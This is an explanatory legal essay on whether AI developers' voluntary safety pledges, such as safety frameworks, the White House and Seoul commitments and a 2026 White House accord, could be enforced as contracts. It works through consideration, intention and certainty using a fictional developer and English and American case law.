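# Can AI developers' voluntary safety pledges be enforced as contracts?

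## What have AI developers promised, and what turns a promise into a contract?

A safety pledge is a public statement in which an AI developer promises to do or not do something for the sake of safety. Developers have made many such pledges since 2023, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, admit outside inspectors, and in some cases withhold a model that turns out to be too dangerous. The pledges range from long policy documents to a single sentence in an essay. Most are voluntary, meaning that no statute required the company to make them, and the companies have usually received nothing in exchange.

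A contract is a promise, or a set of promises, that a court will enforce. As a rule, courts in England and the United States enforce a promise only if the person who received it gave or promised something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A promise without consideration is called a bare promise, and making it seriously and in public is not enough to make it enforceable. Whether a safety pledge could be more than a bare promise depends first on its words and its audience. A company may publish a pledge to the world, sign it alongside a government, or negotiate it with a particular party.

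### Pledges published to the world

The most detailed pledges are safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The typical framework is conditional. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It pledges to test for that capability and to have certain protections in place once a model crosses the threshold. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

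The companies' pledges use different verbs, and a court would notice. OpenAI wrote its central rule in the present tense, saying "We do not deploy" a model whose capabilities it rates as High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and nothing could mitigate the risk. Amazon wrote that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards". xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves it free to use none of them. All twelve companies also reserved the right to revise their frameworks, and Anthropic later used that right to withdraw its pledge to pause.

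A company publishes its framework on a website without addressing it to anyone in particular. Customers, employees, investors, officials and rivals can all read it, and none of them has to do anything in response. California now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, so some of these documents also fulfil a legal duty, but developers owe that duty to the state under a statute, not a contract.

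Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made pledges less formally, on his personal website. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and he proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and pace. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

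Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, combined proposals for legislation with further "voluntary and unilateral actions". Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The announcement of the training delay mostly reported a decision already made, while the fourteen-day wait is a promise about future conduct. Amodei described the actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", which is hard to reconcile with any claim that the company had already bound itself legally.

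Amodei uses "unilateral" to mean that Anthropic acted without waiting for others. In contract law, a unilateral contract is a promise made in return for an act, which the other side accepts by doing the act, as when someone returns a lost dog for a reward. Amodei does not promise anything in return for an act in his essays.

### Pledges signed alongside a government

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to a list of eight commitments at the White House, and eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* cover red-teaming (deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model), information sharing, protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewards for people who report flaws, marking of AI-generated sound and images, public reporting,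 and two broad commitments on research and social benefit. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than the company's most advanced model at the time. The list has a duration, as a contract might, but the companies only "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect, which is weaker than accepting an obligation for that period.

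The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a Seoul summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to them: the seven companies that first agreed to the White House list; Cohere, IBM and xAI from North America; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more had joined by the end of 2025. In the full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, and many company frameworks originated in that commitment. The signatories also promised "not to develop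 or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, which is the strongest promise that a large group of developers has made together.

That promise is weaker because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and because the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. The text describes the commitments as voluntary, and people close to the summit treated them as a step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the UK government announcement that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments.

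The most prominent of these documents is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Trump signed the accord with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. It has one page of terms and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news-agency report, quotes it at length and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

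Under the accord each company is to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes what does not;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
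- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The published extracts contain almost nothing about the accord's legal effect. They include no clause that makes it legally binding or denies that it is, and they name no court, penalty or governing law. The closest passage concerns future legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories then add that, whether or not the law comes to require the measures, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That clause is the best evidence in the accord for calling it a promise. The passage about codifying counts against that reading because it implies that the steps are not yet law, although a private contract would not be "law" in that sense either.

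Trump called the agreement "morally binding" when he spoke to reporters, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He also said that he would appoint someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten would "watch over the whole enterprise". He likened the document to a constitution, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as saying, "I signed it as president." Zuckerberg called it "a set of principles and commitments", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Read the deal* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Critics objected to the agreement's substance as much as its force. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally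 binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

### Pledges negotiated with a counterparty

A developer may also make a safety promise to a specific party as part of a deal. For example, a government department buying access to a model could insist on a term about testing, as could a business customer or the owner of a technology the developer wants to license. In such deals, both sides know who the promisee is, they usually exchange money or something else of value, and lawyers have normally settled the wording.

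Public pledges can lead to agreements of this kind. The accord requires an external auditor, which a company has to engage, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators since Amodei's September essay. Such an engagement can easily be a contract, but its terms are likely to cover access, confidentiality and fees. A contractual right to inspect a model does not by itself give an evaluator the right to stop the company from releasing it.

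### The elements of a contract

The test case is a fictional developer, Larkfield, a Delaware corporation with headquarters in San Francisco and an office in London. In January it publishes a framework on its website with this sentence: "We will not release any model that scores above 50 on our biological-risk test until a filter screens its answers and an outside laboratory has approved the filter." In September it releases a model that scored 70. The model has no filter, and no laboratory has examined it. Nobody paid Larkfield for the promise, no government signed it, and no customer's agreement refers to it.

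Larkfield has broken its word, but to show that it has also broken a contract, a claimant in England would need to establish offer, acceptance, consideration, intention to be legally bound and sufficient certainty. American law groups the elements differently, though the substance overlaps heavily. California's Civil Code lists parties capable of contracting, their consent, a lawful object and consideration. The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Osborn v Kemp* (2010), looked for an intention to be bound, sufficiently definite terms and consideration.

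An **offer** is a proposal of terms that shows the speaker is willing to be bound as soon as the other side agrees. **Acceptance** is that agreement, in words or conduct. Larkfield's sentence is as firm as an offer but contains no proposed exchange. Nothing in it invites readers to buy, sign or do anything else, so it is hard to say what would count as accepting it.

**Consideration** is what the promisee gives, does or promises in exchange. It need not be money, and courts do not generally ask whether the exchange was fair. Larkfield received none. Nothing in the published extracts of the 2026 accord shows that its signatories made their promises in exchange for one from Trump. A claimant could still try to present the accord as such an exchange, because on the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" the technology, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating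 ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." But Trump made his vow at a different event, to the public at large.

English judges assess **intention to be legally bound** by what the parties communicated to each other through words and conduct, not by their private states of mind, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2010). In business agreements, they presume that the parties meant to be bound, and a party who denies this has to prove it. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential but non-binding summary of American contract law, the parties need not show an intention to be legally bound, but showing an intention *not* to affect legal relations may prevent a contract. Delaware's courts, however, do list intention among the elements of a contract, as *Osborn* illustrates.

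Two English cases suggest how a judge might approach the words "morally binding" and "voluntary". In the first, *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), a British manufacturer and an American distributor had stated in their agreement that it was not a formal or legal one and that they only "honourably" pledged themselves to it. The House of Lords gave effect to that clause, so the general arrangement was not binding, although the individual orders placed under it were. The accord resembles that arrangement, but the honour clause was in the document that both sides signed, while "morally binding" was one signatory's comment to the press. The comment would still be evidence of how the parties understood what they were doing.

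"Voluntary" is more open to argument. In *Edwards v Skyways* (1964), an airline had agreed to make an "ex gratia" payment to departing pilots and later argued that the phrase made the agreement non-binding. The judge disagreed, holding that the phrase meant only that the airline admitted no earlier duty to pay. A company can bind itself to do something it previously had no duty to do, so a "voluntary commitment" could be one that a company was free not to make but must keep once it has made it. But Skyways had made a business agreement with identifiable people who gave something up in return, and courts presume that such agreements are binding. The White House and Seoul texts use "voluntary" alongside references to future regulation or evolving practice, where it more naturally means the opposite of "legally required". A judge would probably read it that way, though the word is far less explicit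 than the clause in *Rose and Frank*.

The tense of a pledge also matters. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent company declined to guarantee a loan to its subsidiary and instead wrote to the bank that it was "our policy" to see that the subsidiary could meet its debts. The subsidiary failed and the parent refused to pay. The Court of Appeal held that the letter described the parent's policy at the time of writing and was not a promise about the future. OpenAI's "We do not deploy" could be read the same way, whereas Larkfield's "We will not release" is plainly about the future. The comparison is limited because the bank knew that the parent had refused a guarantee, and readers of a safety framework have had no such warning.

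**Sufficient certainty** means that a court can tell what the promisor had to do. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords refused to enforce a sale "on hire-purchase terms" because such terms varied so widely that nobody could say which ones the parties had meant. The Restatement's test is whether the terms give a basis for deciding whether a breach has occurred and for choosing a remedy. Larkfield's sentence easily meets this test because it specifies a number, a filter and an outside approval. Real pledges are often vaguer. To decide whether a company had "sufficiently minimized" a risk, or had "robust internal controls", a judge would need an outside standard, which the industry is still working out. Courts do give content to words such as "reasonable" in commercial contracts, where trade practice helps them, so vagueness alone would not always make a pledge unenforceable.

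A power to revise a pledge raises a separate problem, because American lawyers call a promise illusory, and treat it as no commitment, if the promisor may drop it whenever it likes. If the promisor must first give notice or publish reasons, as in the Seoul text, the promise has a little more substance, but perhaps only as a promise to explain.

Courts in different jurisdictions would treat the agreement to hold regular meetings on standards differently. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords held that a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal force. But in *SIGA v PharmAthene* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced an express promise to negotiate in good faith along the lines of an agreed term sheet.

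### Which law would a court apply?

The laws of California, Delaware, New York and England are the most likely to matter. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have their headquarters in California, where their managers decide whether to release a model. Many American developers are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs their internal affairs, such as the duties of directors, but incorporation there does not by itself put a company's dealings with outsiders under Delaware contract law. Businesses with no link to New York or England often choose the law of one or the other for large contracts. A New York statute upholds a choice of New York law in most contracts worth at least $250,000, even if the deal has no connection with the state, and Delaware has a similar statute with a threshold of $100,000. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London.

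Where the parties have chosen a law, courts in all four places normally respect the choice. California courts do so if the chosen state has a substantial relationship to the parties or the deal, or if there is another reasonable basis for choosing it. They make an exception when the result would conflict with a fundamental policy of a state with a materially greater interest in the matter. Negotiated deals nearly always contain a choice-of-law clause. The 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul text have none, which is modest evidence that their drafters were not thinking about litigation.

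If the parties haven't chosen a governing law, an English court applies the Rome I Regulation, an EU measure that the United Kingdom kept after Brexit. For most contracts, this in practice selects the law of the home country of the party who does something other than pay. A company's home is generally the place of its central administration. Another country's law applies if the contract is manifestly closer to that country, and consumers have separate protections. New York and Delaware courts instead weigh where the parties negotiated and made the contract, where performance was due, and where each party does business. California courts follow a statute that bases interpretation on the law of the place of performance, and on other questions they compare the interests of the states involved. Federal common law would ordinarily govern a contract with the United States itself, which the accord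 might be because Trump signed it as president.

For Larkfield, most of these routes lead to California, where the company has its headquarters and decides on releases. Suppose a business customer in London sues in the High Court, arguing that the website promise was itself a contract. Under Rome I, the law that would govern the contract if it existed also decides whether it exists, so the English judge would probably have to apply Californian law, with expert witnesses to explain it. If the customer had instead copied Larkfield's sentence into a supply agreement with an English-law clause, the judge would apply English law.

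## Why do courts refuse to enforce a promise given for nothing?

Whichever law governs Larkfield's pledge, a claimant will have difficulty enforcing it because nobody gave Larkfield anything in return. English courts have refused to enforce promises for that reason since at least the eighteenth century, and American courts inherited the rule. Both make exceptions, and in England a promise made by deed can be binding without any exchange.

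### Where the rule comes from

In *Pillans v Van Mierop* (1765), Lord Mansfield, the leading commercial judge of the time, suggested that only spoken promises needed consideration, so a merchant could bind himself by putting his promise in writing. The House of Lords rejected that view in *Rann v Hughes* (1778). A woman administering a dead man's estate had promised to pay one of his debts, of £983, and the creditor's executors sued her personally. She had received nothing for taking on the debt, and the Lords held that she did not have to pay, whether or not her promise was in writing. Chest of Books' *Consideration Eventually Held Necessary* quotes the judges who advised the Lords. They accepted that "every man is, by the law of nature, bound to fulfill his engagements", but said that English law gave no remedy for breach of an agreement made without sufficient consideration, which they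 called *nudum pactum* (a naked agreement).

A developer that publishes a safety framework has put its promise in writing, but under *Rann*, putting a promise in writing does not make up for the lack of an exchange.

A promise given for nothing is not enforceable in a commercial setting either. In June 1874 John Dodds signed a memorandum offering to sell some houses to George Dickinson for £800 and promising to leave the offer open until nine o'clock on Friday morning. On Thursday he sold them to someone else. Open Casebook's *Enforceability*, part of a free online law textbook, reprints the judgments in *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), where the Court of Appeal held that Dodds had been free to sell. Dickinson had given nothing for the promise to wait, so it was a "mere nudum pactum", even though it was as precise as Larkfield's and was made to a named person who wanted to buy.

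Judges have described consideration in two main ways. In *Currie v Misa* (1875), the court defined it as a benefit to the person making the promise or "some forbearance, detriment, loss, or responsibility" on the part of the person receiving it. Forbearance means not doing something one is entitled to do. Read literally, this definition is very wide, because people often gain or lose by a promise without making a deal.

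In *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Co Ltd v Selfridge & Co Ltd* (1915), the House of Lords adopted the jurist Sir Frederick Pollock's tighter definition of consideration as "the price for which the promise of the other is bought". Selfridge, a London department store, had promised a wholesaler that it would not sell Dunlop's tyres below the list price, and that it would pay Dunlop £5 for every tyre it sold in breach. Dunlop sued and lost because it was not a party to the agreement and had given Selfridge nothing for the promise. People who would be safer if Larkfield kept its word are in a similar position, since they have given nothing for its promise.

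### The American bargain test

Under section 71 of the Restatement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021), an act or a return promise counts as consideration only if the parties bargained for it. It must have been "sought by the promisor in exchange for his promise" and given by the promisee in exchange for that promise. This test draws on *The Common Law* (1881), in which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the relationship "reciprocal conventional inducement". It is reciprocal because each side's contribution is a reason for the other's, and conventional because both sides treat the contributions as the terms of a deal, whatever else they may privately hope for.

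A judge can apply the test in four steps:

1. Identify the promise that the claimant wants to enforce.
2. Identify what the promisee did, refrained from doing or promised. It can benefit someone other than the promisor, and someone other than the promisee can supply it.
3. Decide whether the promisor sought that thing in exchange for the promise, judging by the promisor's words and conduct.
4. Decide whether the promisee gave it in exchange for the promise, which normally requires that the promisee knew of the promise.

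The New York case *Hamer v Sidway* (1891) shows that what someone gives in return for a promise need not resemble a payment. An uncle promised his nephew $5,000 if he would give up drinking, tobacco, swearing, and playing cards or billiards for money until he turned 21. The nephew did so, but the uncle died without paying. His estate argued that the nephew had given nothing for the promise because abstaining had only benefited him. The court disagreed because the nephew had been legally free to drink and smoke, and had given up that freedom at his uncle's request. Likewise, under the modern Restatement, if the parties bargained for something, the claimant does not also have to show that it made anyone better or worse off.

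California's Civil Code still treats a benefit or prejudice as consideration, but only if it serves as an inducement to the promisor. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Steiner v Thexton* (2010) that the parties must have bargained for it. Claimants do have one procedural advantage, because the Code makes a written instrument presumptive evidence of consideration and a defendant who denies there was any must prove there was none. A web page addressed to nobody is probably not an "instrument" in this sense. Even if it were, Larkfield could probably rebut the presumption with the page itself, on which it asked readers for nothing.

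### Motives, conditions and chocolate wrappers

People usually have a reason for making a promise, but the judges in *Thomas v Thomas* (1842), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, distinguished that reason from consideration. Shortly before he died, John Thomas said he wanted his wife Eleanor to have the house they lived in. His executors agreed in writing to let her have it while she remained a widow, "in consideration of such desire". She agreed to pay them £1 a year towards the ground rent and to keep the house in repair. One executor later died, and the other turned her out.

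The executors' respect for the dead man's wishes was not consideration, because it did not come from Eleanor. Mr Justice Patteson said, "Motive is not the same thing with consideration." She won because she promised to pay the £1 and do the repairs. If Larkfield's directors made their pledge because they feared helping someone build a biological weapon, that fear was an excellent motive, but it was not consideration, because nobody supplied it in exchange for the pledge.

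A promise can have a condition without being part of an exchange. Open Casebook contrasts a promise to give someone a car with a promise to give it if the other person pays $10,000, and treats the "if" as a sign of exchange. But that sign is sometimes misleading. Samuel Williston, who wrote the leading American treatise on contracts of the early twentieth century, imagined a benevolent man telling a tramp that if he goes round the corner to a clothing shop, he may buy an overcoat on the man's credit. The tramp has to walk to the shop, but no reasonable person would think the man was offering the coat in exchange for the walk. Williston suggested considering whether meeting the condition would benefit the person who made the promise. If it would not, the condition is probably just part of a gift.

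Courts have applied this distinction harshly. In *Kirksey v Kirksey* (1845), an Alabama man wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him, he would let her have a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved her children more than sixty miles. Two years later he made her leave. A jury awarded her $200, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the award because most of the judges thought he had promised only a gift. The judge who wrote the opinion disagreed, and thought her loss and inconvenience should have been enough to make the promise binding. The result can fairly be criticized because the brother-in-law may well have wanted her to come. A modern court might use promissory estoppel to protect her.

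Safety frameworks contain many conditional promises, but nearly all of the conditions concern the developer's own models. Larkfield, for example, promised to hold a model back if it scored above 50. That condition doesn't require readers of the website to do anything. Larkfield's promise is therefore further from a bargain than the promise in *Kirksey*, where the widow at least had to move.

However, once the promisor has asked for something and received it, its value hardly matters. In English law, consideration must be "sufficient" (of a kind the law recognises) but need not be "adequate" (worth as much as the promise). In *Chappell v Nestlé* (1960), Nestlé was selling a pop record for one shilling and sixpence plus three wrappers from its chocolate bars. The owners of the music's copyright, whose royalty depended on the record's price, objected that the money was not the whole price. Nestlé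 threw the wrappers away, but the House of Lords held by a majority that they were part of the consideration because Nestlé had asked for them. Lord Somervell observed that a peppercorn can be good consideration even if the person who receives it dislikes pepper. American courts also avoid weighing the value of an exchange, though many disregard a token dollar that neither side took seriously.

The limits of sufficiency are hard to state. In *White v Bluett* (1853), a son claimed that his father had released him from a debt in return for his promise to stop complaining about how his father was dividing his property. The court held that this was no consideration, because the son had no right to complain. It is not obvious why giving up billiards is consideration when giving up complaining is not. For a safety pledge, though, the difficulty usually arises earlier. Larkfield asked for nothing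 in exchange for its promise, although even a chocolate wrapper would have been enough if it had asked for one.

### Is the rule a good one?

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller gave the best-known explanation of the rule in *Consideration and Form* (1941), part of which Open Casebook reprints. One concern is evidence. If courts enforced promises given for nothing, people could invent or misremember them. Another is caution, since people make generous promises on impulse. Fuller pointed out that both concerns are about how someone makes a promise, and that a formality such as a seal can meet them. He also described a channelling function, in which a recognised form lets people signal that they want their words to have legal effect, so judges do not have to guess. An exchange often serves all these purposes without a formality, because people who give something in return for a promise tend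 to think about it and keep records.

The evidentiary and cautionary reasons have little force against a safety framework, because anyone can save a dated copy of the page and companies presumably do not publish long policies on impulse. They have more force against an executive's remark in an interview. The channelling reason is much stronger. AI developers publish forecasts, mission statements, essays and policies, and if a court could enforce every serious sentence in them, neither the company nor the public would know where its legal duties ended. A company that wants to be bound has well-known ways to bind itself, and its decision not to use them is some evidence that it did not intend to be bound.

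Fuller also recorded a substantive objection, that gratuitous promises matter too little to society and the economy to justify the trouble of enforcing them. That may be true of a promised birthday present, but it is hard to say the same of a promise to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Critics have long wanted to enforce more promises. In *Contract as Promise* (1981), the legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that contract law rests on the moral duty to keep one's word. That duty does not require an exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport seems to be obliged to do so, although the friend has paid nothing. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin criticises the law for such gaps between contract and the morality of promising. In 1937 England's official Law Revision Committee recommended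 that courts enforce written promises even without consideration, but Parliament never acted on this.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that a state that enforces promises for their own sake is merely enforcing morality, which he did not think was a proper aim of contract law. His objection is less persuasive when breaking a promise could injure strangers, because states ordinarily act to prevent harm. But that danger would better justify a statute covering every developer than a contract rule covering only those that had volunteered a promise. Enforcing pledges given for nothing might also discourage companies from making them, or lead more companies to hedge, as xAI did when it wrote that it "may utilize" a safeguard.

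The consideration requirement has survived all this criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even civil-law systems, such as those of continental Europe, favour promises made in an exchange in several ways, though they have no formal equivalent of the requirement. A trial judge hearing a claim against Larkfield would have to apply the rule, whatever its merits.

### What did Larkfield gain from its pledge?

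Suppose Larkfield published its framework partly for its own benefit, and got what it hoped for. Newspapers praised the company, three researchers left a rival to join it, a fund invested $200 million, and a hospital chose its model over a competitor's. Suppose too that they would all truthfully say the pledge influenced them. A claimant could then show that Larkfield had benefited, but would still have to show that it made its promise in exchange for those benefits.

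Reputation is the most general benefit, and developers are open about wanting it. "Safety is how trust is earned," said Jensen Huang of Nvidia on the day he signed the 2026 accord, according to Basu. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. These remarks are evidence of why the companies made their promises, but not that the public gave its trust in exchange. A newspaper reader who thinks better of Larkfield has not agreed to do so, and may later think worse of it without breaking any agreement.

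A good name can be consideration if the promisee undertakes to provide it. In *Allegheny College v National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), a woman had pledged $5,000 to a college to fund scholarships in her name after her death. She paid $1,000 and then withdrew the pledge. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, held that by accepting the first payment the college had implicitly promised to maintain the memorial, and that this promise was consideration for hers. Many lawyers think he stretched the facts to help a charity. Even if his reasoning is accepted, it does not extend to Larkfield, because nobody has taken on a duty to honour Larkfield's name.

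In England, a claimant might instead rely on *Williams v Roffey Bros* (1990). A building contractor had promised a struggling carpenter an extra £575 for each flat he finished, although he was already bound to finish them all. The Court of Appeal enforced the promise because the contractor gained a "practical benefit", such as avoiding a penalty for late completion. By the same reasoning, a better reputation could also count as a benefit. But the parties in that case already had a contract, and the carpenter had carried on working in reliance on the promise. The court did not hold that every promise that benefits the promisor is binding.

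Unlike newspaper readers, recruits, investors and customers give Larkfield something valuable. The researchers work for it, the fund has paid it money, and the hospital pays for access. Ordinarily, though, they do so in exchange for a salary, shares or a service, under a contract with its own terms. The pledge may have persuaded the researchers to join, but Holmes requires inducement in both directions, so Larkfield must also have offered the pledge in order to get their work.

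That would be easy to arrange. If Larkfield's recruiter had written to one of the researchers, "Join us, and we promise you that we will not release a model like that without a filter," the researcher's work could support both the promise about the filter and the promise of a salary. Under the Restatement, one contribution can support several promises, so the researcher would not have to give anything extra in return for the pledge. A fund or a hospital could get the same promise by writing it into its own agreement.

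Developers may also want matching promises from their competitors, since a company that slows down for safety has an obvious interest in its rivals doing the same. One promise can be consideration for another. The accord is the best example, since six companies signed one document on the same day and agreed to meet regularly. Huang said afterwards that developers were "moving together as one" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A claimant could argue that each company gave its promise in return for the other five companies' promises.

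This argument is better than any based on public goodwill, because the promisees are identifiable and each gave a recognised kind of consideration. But in the published extracts, no company makes its promise conditional on the others' or says that it is promising because they are. Six people who each sign a pledge to give up smoking have not necessarily contracted with one another. The promisees would also be the other signatories, who may have little wish to sue. Nor can the argument be used against Larkfield, which published its framework alone.

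### Can a government's decision not to regulate be the price?

The most valuable benefit a developer might gain is freedom from regulation. Suppose a British minister reads Larkfield's framework and shelves a bill that would have required a licence for every new model. Larkfield has avoided great expense. The government has refrained from something it could have done, and forbearance is one of the forms of consideration listed in *Currie v Misa*.

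*Callisher v Bischoffsheim* (1870) appears to help. Callisher was about to sue the government of Honduras for money he believed it owed him. Bischoffsheim promised him some Honduran railway bonds if he would hold off for an agreed time. Bischoffsheim then failed to deliver the bonds and argued that Callisher had given up nothing, because Honduras had never owed him anything. The Court of Queen's Bench held that this made no difference as long as Callisher had honestly believed in his claim, because he had agreed to the delay Bischoffsheim asked for. By analogy, a government would not have to prove that its bill would have passed, only that it had honestly intended to pursue the bill and had given it up because the developer asked.

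The analogy fails for Larkfield because it never asked the minister to shelve the bill. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a husband promised his wife £100 a year during their divorce and did not pay. She had not applied to a court for maintenance, and she argued that this restraint was her consideration. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the husband had not asked her, expressly or by implication, to refrain from applying. The minister's decision to shelve the bill fails as consideration for the same reason.

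Pledges made alongside governments are closer to a deal, since officials and executives discussed them together. But the documents contain little evidence that anyone traded a promise for freedom from regulation. The companies intended their 2023 White House commitments to last until regulations took effect, so they expected to be regulated. Basu reads the 2026 accord's passage about future laws as preserving the possibility of a tougher federal regime. Open Magazine reports that the administration was still considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", which suggests they did not think it had freed them from further rules.

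President Trump's own views make it harder still to argue that the companies agreed to police themselves in return for his leaving them alone. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. English courts do not treat it as consideration when someone refrains from a course they never intended to take, so if Trump opposed new legislation before anyone signed, he gave up nothing by continuing to oppose it. A claimant would need evidence that he had been ready to regulate and had agreed not to in return for the signatures.

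Even if such evidence emerged and a government had expressly promised not to regulate, it might not have had the power to make that promise. Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, the British Parliament cannot bind its successors, and English courts are reluctant to let ministers contract away powers held for the public good. In *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921), Swedish shipowners had obtained a British assurance during the First World War that their ship could leave port if it brought in an approved cargo, but the British authorities then refused to let it go. The judge dismissed the owners' claim, holding that the government could not by contract restrict its freedom of action on matters affecting the welfare of the state. He accepted that ordinary commercial contracts bind the government, and later lawyers have criticised his principle as too broad, but a promise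 not to legislate on AI safety would fall well within it.

American law reaches a similar result. In *Stone v Mississippi* (1880), a company had paid the state for the right to run a lottery for twenty-five years, and the state banned lotteries soon afterwards. The US Supreme Court held that the company had no remedy, because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. A president can promise even less, because only Congress can pass federal statutes and the president cannot make promises for it or for the states. Duball notes that state legislatures have continued to pass their own AI laws.

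A government can, however, promise to pay if it changes the rules. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages. The leading opinion held that the government had agreed to bear the cost of a change in the law, not that it had promised to leave the law alone. A promise like that could be consideration for a safety pledge, but the White House list, the Seoul commitments and the published extracts of the accord contain no such promise.

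A developer could also tell a government, "We will keep this promise for as long as you refrain from legislating," and the government could hold back without promising to. In principle, that restraint could be consideration for the developer's promise, as the nephew's was in *Hamer*, and the government would remain free to legislate whenever it chose. No court appears to have enforced a company's policy pledge on this basis, and a judge might well conclude that both sides were describing a political understanding.

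A regulator's settlement of a particular case is much closer to Callisher. Suppose a consumer-protection agency honestly believes Larkfield misled its customers when it released the September model, and prepares to sue. Larkfield asks the agency to drop the case and, in return, promises in a signed settlement not to release another model scoring above 50 without a filter and an outside laboratory's approval. If the agency has the authority to settle, it has given up its own claim at Larkfield's request. Larkfield has therefore received consideration for this promise, unlike the almost identical one on its website.

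## Can something done before the pledge count as payment for it?

Larkfield asked for nothing in exchange for its January pledge, but a claimant might point to something the company received earlier. Suppose a government institute had tested Larkfield's models free of charge the previous autumn and found faults that the company then fixed. Lawyers call something done before a promise "past consideration". It normally cannot make the promise binding, because nobody can give something in exchange for a promise that does not yet exist. English law makes an exception for some services that the promisor requested, and some American states go further.

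These rules are well established, but no court appears to have applied them to an AI developer's pledge. Any claim about how they would apply to one is therefore an inference from legal doctrine.

### The rule against past consideration

In *Roscorla v Thomas* (1842), a man had already bought a horse when the seller promised him that it was sound and "free from vice". The horse turned out to be vicious. The buyer lost because the only consideration, or payment for the promise, that he alleged was the earlier sale, according to Australian Contract Law's summary of the case. Lord Denman, the chief justice, said that a past consideration could support only a promise that the law would imply anyway, and the law did not imply a promise that a horse was sound.

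A hospital that bought a year's access to Larkfield's model in November would be in much the same position if it sued for breach of the January pledge. The hospital paid for access on the terms agreed in November, and Larkfield later added its promise about biological risk without getting anything in return.

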